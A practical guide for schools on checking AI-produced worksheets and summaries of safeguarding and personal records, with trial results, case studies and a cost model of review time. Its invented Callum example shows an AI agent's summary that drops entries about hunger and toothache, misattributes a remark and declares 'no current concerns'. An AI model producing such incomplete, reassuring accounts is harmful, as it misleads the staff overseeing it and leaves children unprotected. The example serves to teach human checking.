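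According to the training, staff must get the copyright holder's permission before using AI to produce something based on another person's work. Pupils own the copyright in their own writing and artwork. A reviewer can't tell from reading a worksheet whether a colleague made it by pasting a textbook chapter or a pupil's essay into an AI tool, so the reviewer has to ask.

Aila is a lesson-planning assistant from Oak National Academy, a publicly funded provider of free lessons. According to the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) in *AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter*, the teacher chooses what to teach and to which year group, and Aila suggests activities and an objective that fits the National Curriculum. The teacher then improves the plan, in Aila or on her own. Aila's material reaches the class only if the teacher chooses to use it, so the teacher is the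 final check.

Aila also has better material to work from than a general chatbot. According to Oak National Academy's *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)*, an official record of the system, the tool finds similar lessons in Oak's own collection and shows them to the teacher. Oak National Academy says Aila draws on these quality-assured lessons "wherever possible", and quotes a senior teacher who has "faith" in it for that reason. Good source material should reduce errors, but new questions and answers can still be wrong. A teacher who trusts the collection may also skip the check that the design relies on.

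### Time saved and quality kept

The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds trials in English schools, has tested planning with AI twice. Its *Teachers using ChatGPT alongside a guide to support them* describes the first trial, published in 2024, which involved 259 teachers in 68 secondary schools. Half of the teachers used ChatGPT, with a guide, to prepare Year 7 and 8 science lessons, and the others used no generative AI. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, the summary by the independent evaluator, NFER, gives weekly preparation times of 56.2 minutes for the ChatGPT group and 81.5 minutes for the others, a saving of 31%. A panel of science teachers rated a sample of resources from both groups without knowing how they were made, and the evaluators found no evidence of a difference in quality.

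That is encouraging, but NFER also reports that teachers typically used ChatGPT for a single activity in about a third of their lessons, so much of what the panel saw may have involved little AI use.

The second trial tested Aila with 464 primary teachers over ten weeks in autumn 2025. The comparison group could use any other AI tool. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* reports that the Aila group spent about 2.5 hours a week on preparation and the comparison group 3.3 hours, a difference of roughly 49 minutes. Independent teachers assessed the resources, and those from the Aila group were no worse. But teachers used Aila for only about 7% of lessons in an average week, so the quality result also reflects the two groups' planning as a whole more than the worksheets Aila produced.

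The assessors compared finished resources, after teachers had had the chance to correct them, so neither result shows what share of errors the teachers caught. A good tool with careless checkers could produce the same result as a poor tool with careful ones. The EEF concludes that teachers still need to check AI materials for accuracy, sequence and fit with their pupils. Its next trial, of guidance on Microsoft Copilot in colleges, runs from February to May 2027 and will again compare planning time and the quality of materials.

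### Whether teachers spot the errors

Studies of teachers at work come closer to answering this. In *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?*, Walkington, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded seven US maths teachers as they used ChatGPT to rewrite 143 textbook problems around their pupils' interests. After their opening requests, the teachers sent another 415 prompts, many of them asking for corrections. They objected to half a coin, a driver breaking the speed limit, a scenario that tracked a person's weight, and a rewrite that turned a boy and a girl into two boys. The researchers classed 92 prompts as about unrealistic numbers or quantities and 64 as about unrealistic situations, but only 16 as about the difficulty or clarity of the maths.

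Writing and checking each problem took about four minutes. At that rate, one new version of a ten-question assignment takes 40 minutes, and the researchers gave up their original plan to write four versions of each problem.

These teachers probably checked more carefully than they would when preparing lessons on their own. They had two hours of training, researchers watched them, and they had to explain their decisions aloud. The study recorded the faults that teachers repaired but did not count those they missed. Walkington and her co-authors write that putting a teacher in the loop does not ensure that the teacher will check, or that the check will work.

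In the other maths study, which had eight teachers and 212 problems, four AI agents checked each problem for accuracy, realism, reading level and relevance before the teacher saw it. Teachers accepted 166 of the problems (78%) unchanged and found no mathematical errors in the final versions. But in 18 of the 422 sets of comments, pupils said the maths was unclear, and one wrote that "the problem itself didn't make sense". The agents may have removed nearly all the errors and left only some clumsy wording, or teachers may have checked less carefully because the agents had already checked the problems. The study relied on what teachers and pupils noticed, so it can't show which explanation is right.

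Older research is less reassuring. Walkington, Feng and their colleagues cite two studies as evidence that teachers can struggle to find mistakes in AI-written problems. One of them, *Secondary mathematics teachers' experiences of using ChatGPT to design probability and statistics test questions* (Kwon and Ko, 2024), analysed the ChatGPT conversations and survey answers of 22 teachers. Researchers can't work out what share of errors teachers catch just by counting repairs, because they also need to know in advance how many errors there are.

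### When the worksheet stops being the easy case

The Aila trial found the greatest benefits among teachers who were new to the profession or less confident in their subject knowledge, and teachers found the tool particularly useful for unfamiliar topics. These teachers are also the least able to see that the puck question is wrong. One teacher interviewed for *Standard-Anchored Delegation* had two AI-supported lessons fail and succeeded only after going back to the textbook. That teacher now reads the text first and uses AI once the topic makes sense. Another warned that AI can give wrong content a polished structure, and that a teacher without a grounding in the subject would pass it on. A non-specialist should also read the textbook before using AI, and ask a specialist to work through the answer key. If no specialist has time, a published worksheet is the safer choice.

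Sharing a resource changes the check as well. When a science department or a group of schools puts a worksheet on a shared drive, its author can't correct a mistake in the next day's lesson, and each teacher who downloads it may assume that somebody else has worked through the questions. *Shiksha Copilot* (2025) describes a division of labour for AI lesson plans in Indian schools that would help. Curators focus on accuracy and on whether a plan will work across many classrooms, and teachers then tailor it to their own class. The curators found that the AI's learning objectives were often superficial and needed extensive editing. An English department could do something similar by having a specialist work through every question before a sheet goes on the drive and put their name and the date on it, so that colleagues know whom to tell about a mistake. Sharing a sheet more widely may also raise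 its consequence grade.

Pupils who use a worksheet at home have no teacher to ask and often cannot tell when something is wrong. In *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026), an account of a course that replaced lectures with weekly tests, 7 of 18 students said they could rarely or only sometimes tell when an AI explanation was wrong. The group was small and judging its own ability, and students who miss errors may not know that they do. If pupils mark their own homework, a wrong answer key is worse than none, because a pupil who correctly works out that the cyclist travels at 5 m/s will mark it wrong and may then change the method to get 18. For homework, revision and cover lessons, the teacher should work every question before the sheet goes out.

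## Check an agent's summary of safeguarding or personal records

A safeguarding lead can't check a summary of a pupil's file just by reading it, as a teacher can with a worksheet, because the summary doesn't show what else is in the records.

People use "checking" to mean either reading the summary or doing a source check, which compares it with the records. A source check confirms that the records support each statement and looks for anything the summary leaves out. A reviewer who starts with the summary can easily confirm its statements and feel that she has finished before she has looked for omissions.

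Reading the summary is still worthwhile, but someone who has read only the summary should not record it as reviewed, because the next person will assume she looked at the file.

### What fluent text can hide

The most damaging errors in a summary of someone's records can all sit inside perfectly good prose.

- Omission: the agent leaves out a whole entry, or the one line in it that mattered.
- Softened wording: "she's scared of her uncle" becomes "she has a difficult relationship with her uncle".
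- Wrong speaker: a neighbour's remark turns up as the mother's. Readers weigh a remark by who made it, so the same words can take on a different meaning.
- Merged or reordered events: bruises in March and June become "a bruise". Or a child's complaint about her father moves to after the school's phone call to him, and now looks like a reaction to the call.
- Unopened records: the agent never looked at a scanned letter, an email attachment or a note under a misspelt surname.

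A single wrong word is hard to spot if it fits its sentence. In *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, a study of speech recognition for police work, linguists sorted each mistranscribed word by whether it "made sense" in context and whether it changed the meaning considerably. They did this to judge how such errors might affect human checking.

The person harmed by an error in a summary can rarely object. A child doesn't normally see the summary that staff take into a meeting about her, and neither does a neighbour whose remark the agent attributed to someone else. Asylum applicants are in a similar position. According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law website, the Home Office does not share the output of its AI tools with them. The lawyers also understood that applicants do not learn that officials will use AI.

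The summary may also outlast the meeting. Colleagues will read it because it is shorter than the file, and it may go with the child to another school, where nobody will remember what happened. The education news site Tes noted in its coverage of the draft 2026 safeguarding guidance for England that the lead must already ensure a new school receives the child protection file as soon as possible. Adults who grew up in care may also ask for their files decades later. Hoyle, Shepherd and colleagues write in *Child Social-Care Recording and the Information Rights of Care-Experienced People* that such records have long-term effects on memory and identity.

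The 2026 edition of the statutory guidance, *Keeping children safe in education* (2015), has applied since 1 September. Governing bodies should make sure that all staff read its first part, including those who do not work directly with children. This matters for summaries too, because a receptionist or lunchtime supervisor may have written the note that supplies the missing information.

### A file with fourteen entries

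Take an invented Year 7 pupil, Callum. Between September and June, staff add fourteen entries to his file.

| No. | Date | Written by | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 September | Form tutor | Settling in. Misses his primary school friends. |
| 2 | 1 October | Attendance officer | Late six times in three weeks. Letter home. |
| 3 | 8 October | Attendance officer | Rang Mum. She says he keeps missing the bus. |
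| 4 | 16 October | Head of year | Met Mum, her partner Dean, and Gran. Gran says mornings are "chaos". Dean says Callum "always has a proper breakfast". Agreed he will get the earlier bus. |
| 5 | 7 November | PE teacher | No kit. Lent him some. |
| 6 | 21 November | Attendance officer | On time every day since half-term. Concern closed. |
| 7 | 9 December | Lunchtime supervisor | Asking other pupils for their leftovers. Said there was "nothing in" at home last night. Gave him a sandwich. |
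| 8 | 14 January | Science teacher | Row with lab partner. Both apologised. |
| 9 | 29 January | School office | Toothache. Says he has had it since Christmas. Rang home, left a message. |
| 10 | 12 February | Form tutor | Good report. Wants to join running club. |
| 11 | 3 March | Librarian | Overdue book. Returned it next day. |
| 12 | 27 March | Attendance officer | 96% attendance this term. |
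| 13 | 28 April | Maths teacher | Moving up a set. |
| 14 | 10 June | Form tutor | Trip form in. Looking forward to it. |

The safeguarding lead then asks an AI agent for a summary. It writes:

> Callum's file contains one concern, about lateness in the autumn term (entries 2 and 3). The school met his family on 16 October and agreed that he would catch an earlier bus (entry 4). His grandmother said that he "always has a proper breakfast" (entry 4). He was on time every day after half-term, and the school closed the concern on 21 November (entry 6). There are no current concerns.

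If the lead reads only this summary, she will probably find nothing wrong. The dates run in order, the concern has a beginning and an end, and the tone is suitable. The only clue is that the summary was written in June but stops in November. An alert reader might ask what has happened since, but she would have to open the file to find out.

Suppose she follows the citations instead. She opens entries 2, 3, 4 and 6 and finds that it was Dean who vouched for the breakfasts. That matters because Gran has a more independent view of the home, and she said that mornings were chaos. The lead will find this only if she reads the whole entry. If she searches for the quoted words, she will find them and may move on. No citation leads to entries 7 and 9. The most important sentence in the summary, "There are no current concerns", has no citation because no single record can show that there is nothing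 to worry about.

When she reads all fourteen entries, she finds a boy who asked for other children's leftovers in December and had gone weeks with toothache by the end of January. Hunger and untreated pain within two months are a reason to ask about neglect, even though a child can exaggerate about an empty fridge and a parent may already have booked the dentist. The file doesn't show that anyone rang home again. The missing PE kit and Gran's remark also look less ordinary now. None of this proves neglect, but the lead should talk to Callum and his family, which the summary gave her no reason to do.

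Even the whole file may not contain everything the school knows. Suppose that in May Gran emailed the form tutor to say she was worried about Callum's weight, and the tutor meant to add the email to the file but forgot.

| Check | What the lead opens | Wrong speaker | Entries 7 and 9 | Gran's email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the summary | Nothing | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Following the citations | Entries 2, 3, 4 and 6 | Found, if she reads all of entry 4 | Missed | Missed |
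| Reading the whole file | All 14 entries | Found | Found, if she connects them | Missed |
| Reading the file and checking where the agent searched | All 14 entries and the search log | Found | Found, if she connects them | Found, if she sees that the search left out email and looks there |

The agent may have left out entries 7 and 9 because staff had saved them as general notes and it searched only for entries marked as concerns. Or it may have read both and judged each too minor for a short summary, which would be fair for either entry alone. The lead can't tell from the page which happened. A wider search would fix only the first problem.

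### How to do the source check

1. **Confirm which records the agent searched.** Look at the system's log for the places it searched, the dates and spellings it used, and any files it failed to open. Compare this with what the school holds, including email, paper notes and the file from the previous school. The agent's own assurance that it read everything is not a log. If there is no log, the reviewer has to do the search herself.
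2. **Read the source before the summary.** The teacher likewise answers each question before she looks at the key.
3. **List the facts that must appear.** For a safeguarding file, these would include anything the child said about home, injuries, hunger or untreated illness, who lives with the child, earlier referrals and what came of them, and any question that nobody followed up. Facts that count against a concern belong on the list too. Only then should the reviewer open the summary and tick them off.
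4. **Check names, dates and speakers.** For each remark, find out who made it, who wrote it down and whether that person heard it directly. Siblings with the same surname and a father and stepfather who are both "Dad" in the notes need particular care. Put the events in date order and see whether the summary keeps that order.
5. **Check that uncertainty survived.** "Says he has had it since Christmas" should not become "has had toothache since Christmas". The opposite error is as bad, when a teacher's plain "I saw the bruise" turns into "a possible bruise". Words such as "resolved" and "no concerns" need a record behind them that shows who reached that view and when.
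6. **Decide who may see the text.** A meeting about attendance may not need the detail of a parent's illness. But the draft guidance was clear, according to Tes, that fears about sharing information must not get in the way of protecting a child, so the lead should cut what is irrelevant without cutting what is merely awkward.

If the lead applied these steps to Callum's file, she would correct who is identified as the speaker and replace the last sentence with something like this: "On 9 December Callum asked other pupils for their leftovers and said there was 'nothing in' at home. On 29 January he told the office that he had had toothache since Christmas. Staff left a message at home, and the file records no reply. Nobody has yet looked into what he said about food or the toothache."

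The lead can simply correct a wrong date, but a missing entry of this kind is more serious because it shows that the agent's selection is unreliable for this file. She should stop relying on the agent's summary as a guide to what matters and write her own from the list in step 3. She should date her summary, name the person who checked it and state which records it covers, so that later readers know its limits. She should keep it with the original entries and never replace them with it.

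All this is manageable for fourteen short entries, but it takes far longer for six years of records.

### A reply that names nobody

People who ask an organisation for their personal data are entitled to their own information, but not automatically to information about others. Suppose a mother asks her son's school for everything it holds about him. Her son, Owen, is in Year 9. An agent collects seventy records, replaces other people's names with "another pupil" or "a member of staff", and drafts a covering letter. One entry now reads: "Another pupil told the librarian that Owen had shown him a knife on the way back from the chess final."

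Only two pupils went to the chess final, so Owen will know at once who reported him, and his mother may too. A reviewer who checks the entry for names and compares it with the original will find no names and no errors, but neither check covers what the people who receive the reply already know.

OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) explains how the law in the Australian state of Victoria, where OVIC is the information commissioner's office, defines personal information. Information is personal if someone could reasonably work out whom it concerns, with or without a name. A record with the names removed may still identify somebody through its remaining details or through other sources.

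The reviewer should therefore read each entry as Owen would, and ask the staff member who wrote it who could recognise the people in it. Removing "on the way back from the chess final" might be enough, but the mention of the librarian may also identify the boy. If no wording is safe, the school's data protection officer should decide whether to withhold the entry. The reviewer also needs to open the files as the school will send them, because anyone may be able to copy the text under a black box, and an email may include the whole earlier conversation below it.

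Removing every mention of another person is also a mistake. *Children's voices missing from care records, study warns* (Sharman, 2019) reports on research led by University College London, which found that councils had heavily censored many care records to remove third-party information. This could make care leavers feel dehumanised and powerless. Owen's mother has good reason to know that someone reported her son for carrying a knife, even if she shouldn't learn who. The school should note the reason for each removal so that it can explain the decision if she challenges it. It should also check for missing records, since the agent may have searched for "Owen" and missed entries where a teacher used only his initials.

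### A doll in a court report

The same OVIC investigation shows how a summary can understate a danger. In December 2023 Victoria's child protection department told the regulator that one of its workers had used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court. The report was meant to help the court decide whether a young child needed protection. The child's parents had been charged with sexual offences, though not against the child.

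One passage recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. A later passage listed the same doll among the "age-appropriate toys" given as evidence of how well the parents supported the child's development. The department's analysis also found that the phrase "alleged misconduct" played down sexually deviant and violent behaviour.

The worker said they used to check ChatGPT's text and change it so that it was relevant and made sense. The team manager then reviewed and signed off the report, which went to the court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a lawyer for the department noticed the odd language and doubted the risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. OVIC found that the errors had not changed any decision about the child.

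Since the report mentioned the doll twice, an attentive reader could have caught that contradiction on the page. Two people missed it, which suggests that reading a report may be a weak safeguard even against errors visible in the text. "Alleged misconduct" would have been harder to catch, because only someone who knew the allegations could tell that the phrase understated them. A current model would probably be less likely to confuse the doll with an ordinary toy, but also less likely to leave the strange phrasing that alerted the lawyer.

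The department then had senior staff review all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled in a year. They found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100, though none was as serious as the court report. The reviewers often found it hard to tell whether bad content came from ChatGPT or from poor practice in the unit, and they sometimes disagreed about the same document. It is much easier to label AI-drafted text when someone writes it than to identify it a year later.

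OVIC also found, on the balance of probabilities, that the worker had entered names and other personal details into ChatGPT, and so disclosed them to its maker, OpenAI. It ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff until 5 November 2026. Checking the finished text could not have undone that disclosure, so a school has to decide which tools may receive its records before it plans how to review their output.

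### What social workers found in their notes

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, has done the widest study of such errors in UK social care. The study covered transcription tools, which record a conversation and turn it into a draft case note. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, described it in CELCIS's February 2026 webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* The team carried out 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who used the tools, but also with council managers and outside experts. Participants came from 17 local authorities, and the fieldwork ran from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a UK community interest company.

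One social worker's draft said that a person had described symptoms of suicidal ideation, which nobody had mentioned in the conversation. The social worker removed the claim before the note reached the council's system. Other social workers found misspelt names, the wrong people's names and language about children that one called "horrific". Some drafts included small talk about the weather or pets that wasn't false but made it hard to find a discussion about a child's distress at her parents' arguments.

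Everyone Bruff's team spoke to agreed that the social worker must check the draft, but they disagreed about what that meant. Some spent two minutes looking for glaring errors and then pasted the text into the council's system. Others went through it line by line and saved no time. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, gives a range from a few minutes to hours. Nobody reported an uncorrected error in their own records, though people had seen what they took to be AI errors in colleagues' work. These accounts can't all be right unless those errors were all made by people the team didn't speak to.

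These social workers had also been in the conversation, so they could remember that nobody had talked about suicide. Memory is unreliable, but a safeguarding lead checking an agent's summary of a six-year file can hardly use it at all. The lead wasn't there for most of what the file records, and some of the staff who wrote the entries may have left.

Some faults only show up across many summaries. Parker warns that a low-level but persistent gender bias might be harder for a social worker to spot than plainly inaccurate content. If the tool tends to describe boys' behaviour as more dangerous than girls', each summary can look reasonable by itself. An organisation can test for this by changing only the sex of the person in a set of notes and comparing the tool's summaries of both versions. An individual reviewer can't do that during a normal check.

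The study was small and qualitative, so it can't show how often errors occur. Bruff explained that councils mostly evaluate these tools one authority at a time and tend to measure time saved rather than the quality of records. Parker adds that councils have no detailed information on how the tools compare for accuracy or bias. The University of Oxford has planned a study comparing GPs' own notes with AI-generated ones, and social care needs a similar comparison.

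### The time that people get back

Most social workers in the study were enthusiastic despite these errors, and their reasons should be taken seriously. Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), which the Department for Education published, cites a survey of 350 social workers by their professional association. On average, they worked 45 hours a week, including 29 at a computer or on paperwork and 11 face to face with children and families.

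Some of Bruff's interviewees said that transcription tools halved the time they spent writing documents, while others saved two or three minutes now and then. Some could finish work at a normal hour for the first time in years. Interviewees also felt more present when they weren't typing, and one used the extra time to ask children ordinary questions, such as how school had gone. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, told the same CELCIS webinar that staff in a pilot had saved up to nine hours a week on average. His council requires workers to edit and take responsibility for every note before it enters the records, and first-line managers add a further check. The council trained 1,100 staff but made the tool optional, and about 300 use it regularly.

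The best argument for the tools, which Parker makes, is that their notes may be as good as or better than an overstretched social worker's. The same could be true in a school, where a lead with twenty minutes before a meeting and no summary may skim the file and miss entry 7 too. An agent that puts records in order and finds documents could help her read more of the file in that time. The gain disappears if she reads the summary instead of the file, and Parker argues that organisations should protect the saved time for checking rather than treating it as an efficiency gain.

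### What the asylum pilot measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports tests of a tool that summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. The trial had two eight-week phases in 2024. In the first, 60 decision-makers used the summaries and 15 did not. In the second, 45 used them and 15 did not. Staff logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

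Technical specialists checked every summary for accuracy before anyone used it. They removed the 9% that were inaccurate or left something out, and those cases went ahead in the usual way. Decision-makers with the tool then took 23 minutes (32%) less to review a transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Decisions sampled from each group were of similar quality.

We can learn little from this result about whether decision-makers would have caught the bad summaries, because the specialists had already removed them. A school without such specialists would give the safeguarding lead all of its summaries, including the bad ones. The 9% figure also covers only the flaws that the specialists recognised, and the evaluation doesn't separate omissions from false statements. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), by Open Rights Group, a campaign group that opposes the tools, argues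 that omissions may affect case outcomes in ways that are neither transparent nor predictable.

The time saving is also ambiguous, because people who had read a summary may have found their way around the transcript more quickly, as some of them said, or may have read less of it. In a written answer of 28 April 2026, in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the minister said that decision-makers must read all the evidence in each claim. If they do, the summary can only help them find their way around it. No interviewee thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people are not good judges of that.

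To keep the pilot simple, the summaries had no references to the transcript, and some users said this reduced the time they saved. Of the 26 people who answered the survey, only 42% felt the summary gave them the right amount of information, and 23% (about six people) were not fully confident in it. References would help users check what the summary contains but, as Callum's file shows, would not help them find what it leaves out.

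### What the public thinks a check involves

Families may accept AI notes if a person reviews them. In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (2026), Meers, Leishman and colleagues asked carers in England to read a story about Alex, a fictional adult whose social worker visits to assess what support he needs. In one version, the social worker typed notes. In another, she recorded the conversation and corrected an AI tool's summary of it. In the third, she used the AI summary without checking it. The researchers assigned the versions at random and analysed 1,102 responses. The figures below are the percentage who agreed with each statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

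| The process... | Typed notes | AI notes, reviewed | AI notes, not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| provided enough information for a fair decision | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
| was transparent | 35.4 | 41.1 | −20.0 |
| treated Alex as a person | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
| respected Alex's privacy | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |

People's ratings of reviewed AI notes and typed notes did not differ significantly on five of the nine measures of fairness. Review did not remove their doubts about privacy or about whether the process treated Alex as a person. The sample came from an online panel and wasn't representative, and the story was about an adult with mobility problems. Parents might be less comfortable with AI notes about their child's safety.

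In the version with review, participants read that the social worker had checked the summary accurately reflected the conversation and had corrected it where necessary. They were therefore approving of something close to a check against the source. The experiment doesn't show what carers would think of a two-minute review, which is what some social workers in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study gave their drafts.

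## Set the time for each review

A school can find out how long a check takes by timing someone who does it properly. This step is easy to skip because AI tools are usually promoted as a way to save time, and staff are then left to review the outputs in whatever time remains.

### Time a real check

1. Choose about ten outputs of the same kind, including some that draw on very long records.
2. Ask a competent person to do the whole check that the consequence grade calls for. For a safeguarding summary, that means the full source check, with the search log and the corrections. Nobody should tell her how long it ought to take.
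3. Time her from opening the first record to filing the corrected version.
4. Multiply the average by the number of outputs a day.
5. Compare the result with the hours that reviewers really have after lessons, meetings and emergencies.

The time set for each review should be the average, not the time a typical file takes. If five checks take 20, 25, 30, 35 and 140 minutes, the median is 30 minutes, but the average is 50 because one child has a very thick file. A group of schools planning ten checks a day at 30 minutes each would set aside five hours but need more than eight.

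*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses the comparison in step 5 as an inequality. The number of outputs times the reviewer minutes each one needs must not exceed the minutes available. When it does, some outputs get no review or all of them get a less thorough one. The paper is theoretical, but it cites evidence from patent offices. Promoted examiners, who get fewer hours for each application, search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

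Reviewers also need some spare time. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies standard queueing theory to teams that review AI drafts. In its model, the average wait depends partly on ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's time spent working. That factor is 4 when the team is busy 80% of the time and 19 when it is busy 95% of the time. The wait is even longer when checks vary a lot in length, as they do for safeguarding files.

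Timing reviews shows how much they cost, but not which errors reviewers would miss with less time. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of error-checking in US food benefits, allows five minutes for each case the AI flags, then tries 2.5 and 10. The cost changes, but the simulation assumes that reviewers correct the same errors however long they take. That assumption is good enough for estimating a budget but not for setting review times, because a lead who has 2.5 minutes for a six-year file will not find what she would have found in an hour.

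### A simple model of when to stop

The illustrative model below uses invented numbers to compare the minutes a reviewer spends with the harm she prevents.

- *p* is the chance that an output contains a serious error.
- *L* is the harm from missing that error, measured in minutes of staff effort.
- *q* is the highest catch rate that the reviewer could reach with unlimited time.
- *τ* (tau) measures how slowly the check works. After τ minutes the reviewer has found about 63% of what she would ever find.
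- *t* is the number of minutes she spends.

After t minutes, her catch rate is q(1 − e^(−t/τ)). It climbs quickly at the start and then flattens out. The total expected cost is her time plus the expected harm from what she misses:

t + pL[1 − q(1 − e^(−t/τ))]

Another minute of checking is worth spending as long as it prevents more than a minute's worth of harm. The two are equal at

t = τ · ln(pLq/τ)

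If this comes out negative, the best time is zero.

| | Worksheet | Safeguarding summary |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious error (p) | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Harm in staff minutes (L) | 60 | 40,000 |
| Highest possible catch rate (q) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Slowness of the check (τ) | 4 | 15 |
| Best time | 1.2 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Catch rate at that time | 23% | 89% |

Ten summaries a day would therefore need 12 hours of checking, which is more than one person's working day.

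Other authors use much the same curve. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint by an independent researcher, takes it from 1940s search theory, which describes someone looking steadily for something without knowing where it is. Bartolucci and Vivo add a floor for errors that no amount of review removes, which serves the same purpose as q. Nobody has fitted the curve to people checking summaries of records. In Lijo's experiment, the reviewer was an AI model checking company figures. It caught 32% of the planted errors when it could look up one line of the accounts, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

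A pupil's file does not quite fit the curve either. If the lead reads six years of entries in order, she won't see a note from the fifth year until she has read the first four. The school should therefore treat the time she needs to read the records as a minimum, and use the model mainly to see which of its guesses matter.

### What makes the best time longer or shorter

More harm justifies more review time, but the time should grow more slowly than the harm. Multiplying L by ten adds 2.3τ minutes to the best time. For the safeguarding summary, that raises it from 72 minutes to 106. For a worksheet that a whole department will use, raising L from 60 to 600 increases the best time from 1.2 minutes to about ten, roughly what a teacher needs to work through twelve questions.

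In about a minute, a teacher can read the sheet but not work out the answers. On these numbers, that reading reduces the expected total staff time only from 6 minutes to 5.8. But L counts only staff time here. If thirty pupils each lose ten minutes to a wrong answer key and the school counts those minutes too, the best review time rises to more than eight minutes.

The best review time is not very sensitive to p and L, which nobody knows well. Halving either one takes about ten minutes off the summary's 72, but doubling τ from 15 to 30 raises the best time to 123 minutes. So a school learns more from timing real checks than from arguing about whether the loss from a missed disclosure is 20,000 minutes or 40,000.

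Faster checking helps too. If the summary linked each statement to its record and came with a readable search log, τ might fall from 15 to 10 and the best time to 52 minutes. Lijo reaches a similar conclusion and adds that a more accurate AI model, by itself, mostly shortens checking. A reviewer who always stops at the best time lets through errors she could have found at the same rate as before, though a better model would reduce the errors she could never have found.

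None of this applies to a reviewer who doesn't have the source. Her q for omissions is close to zero, and with the summary's numbers, the best review time is zero whenever q is below 0.0075. The summary still needs to be checked, so the school should give her the records before it gives her more time.

Trusting the tool too much does more harm than trusting it too little. Suppose the lead believes that serious errors are ten times rarer than they really are. Using the same formula, she stops after 37 minutes. This saves 35 minutes but raises the expected harm from missed errors by 135, a net loss of about 100. If she believes that errors are ten times more common than they really are, she spends 35 minutes too many, for a net loss of about 21. When the error rate is uncertain, the school should allow more time.

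### Putting a number on harm to a child

Many safeguarding leads would refuse to put a number on harm to a child, with good reason. The 40,000 minutes in the example, about 670 hours, is the staff time the school would give up to prevent one missed disclosure, not what a child's safety is worth. A number like that is also easy to abuse, since a head who can't fit 72 minutes into the timetable can lower L until the answer fits. Whoever sets L should do it before anyone adds up the review time.

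A school that refuses to put a figure on the harm of a missed disclosure still implies one when it sets a review time. If the example's other numbers stay the same, two minutes per summary is the best time only if a missed disclosure is as bad as losing about six hours of staff time, and forty minutes is best only if it is as bad as losing about 80 hours. A school that allows two minutes has probably never considered whether it believes the six-hour figure.

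An alternative is to decide how many missed errors are acceptable and work back to the time. With the same p, q and τ:

| Summaries that go out with a serious error | Minutes for each check |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 33 |
| 1 in 150 | 49 |
| 1 in 200 | No amount of time is enough |

The last row follows from the ceiling on the catch rate. Five summaries in 100 contain a serious error, and the reviewer will always miss a tenth of those, so at least one summary in 200 will still contain a serious error after review. A school that wants a lower rate has to let the reviewer see more, use a tool that makes fewer errors, or have a person write the summary.

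Governors will probably find a maximum error rate easier to discuss than how many hours of work a missed disclosure is worth, and the school can test the rate with seeded errors. Setting a rate still requires an estimate of p, and it still implies a value for a missed disclosure, which is 50 hours of work at a rate of one in 100. Small rates can also look better than they are. At ten summaries a day, one in 100 means a serious error goes out every two weeks. For records about children's safety, a school should set the rate first and then use the cost model to check whether it is too lax.

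### When the hours do not exist

Suppose the safeguarding lead has two protected hours a day. At 72 minutes per summary, she can check eight of the fifty the agent could write in a week, or six if she keeps a fifth of her time free for emergencies.

The school could train more reviewers, but that may help only for a while. Naito shows that when the work grows by a fixed percentage every year, extra capacity only postpones the overload. At 30% annual growth, doubling the reviewers' capacity delays it by 2.6 years. That argument concerns patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone may submit as much as they like. A school decides how many summaries its agent writes, so it can ask for fewer. It might ask for one only when someone is about to make a decision about the child, and leave the agent out of routine meetings.

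If the school can't cut the number far enough, it should drop the tool for this purpose. The lead then reads the files she has time for, and everyone knows which ones she has not read.

The school should not let the same reviewer check everything faster, although this will happen by default. Bartolucci and Vivo show that it can even be rational. Every minute on one draft delays all the others, so under pressure a reviewer checks only the riskier-looking drafts and spends less time on those, but an omission doesn't make a summary look risky. To keep checks from being least thorough on the busiest days, the school needs a daily cap on summaries, and the agent should stop when it reaches the cap.

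A log of review times can show that a check never took place, but it can't prove that a reviewer checked carefully, because someone can leave a file open for an hour without reading it.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The US health insurer Cigna is an extreme case. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm flagged any mismatch between the test or procedure and the patient's diagnosis, and a doctor signed off the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off fifty took ten seconds. Insurance law in many states requires a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

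At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At ten minutes each, they would take 50,000 hours, or about 150 doctors working full-time for the two months. Former executives told ProPublica that a properly processed denial could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the claims. Cigna had previously paid cheaper claims because that was less expensive than denying them, which was a lawful response to a shortage of reviewers. The new system made denials cheap by having doctors sign them without reviewing the claims.

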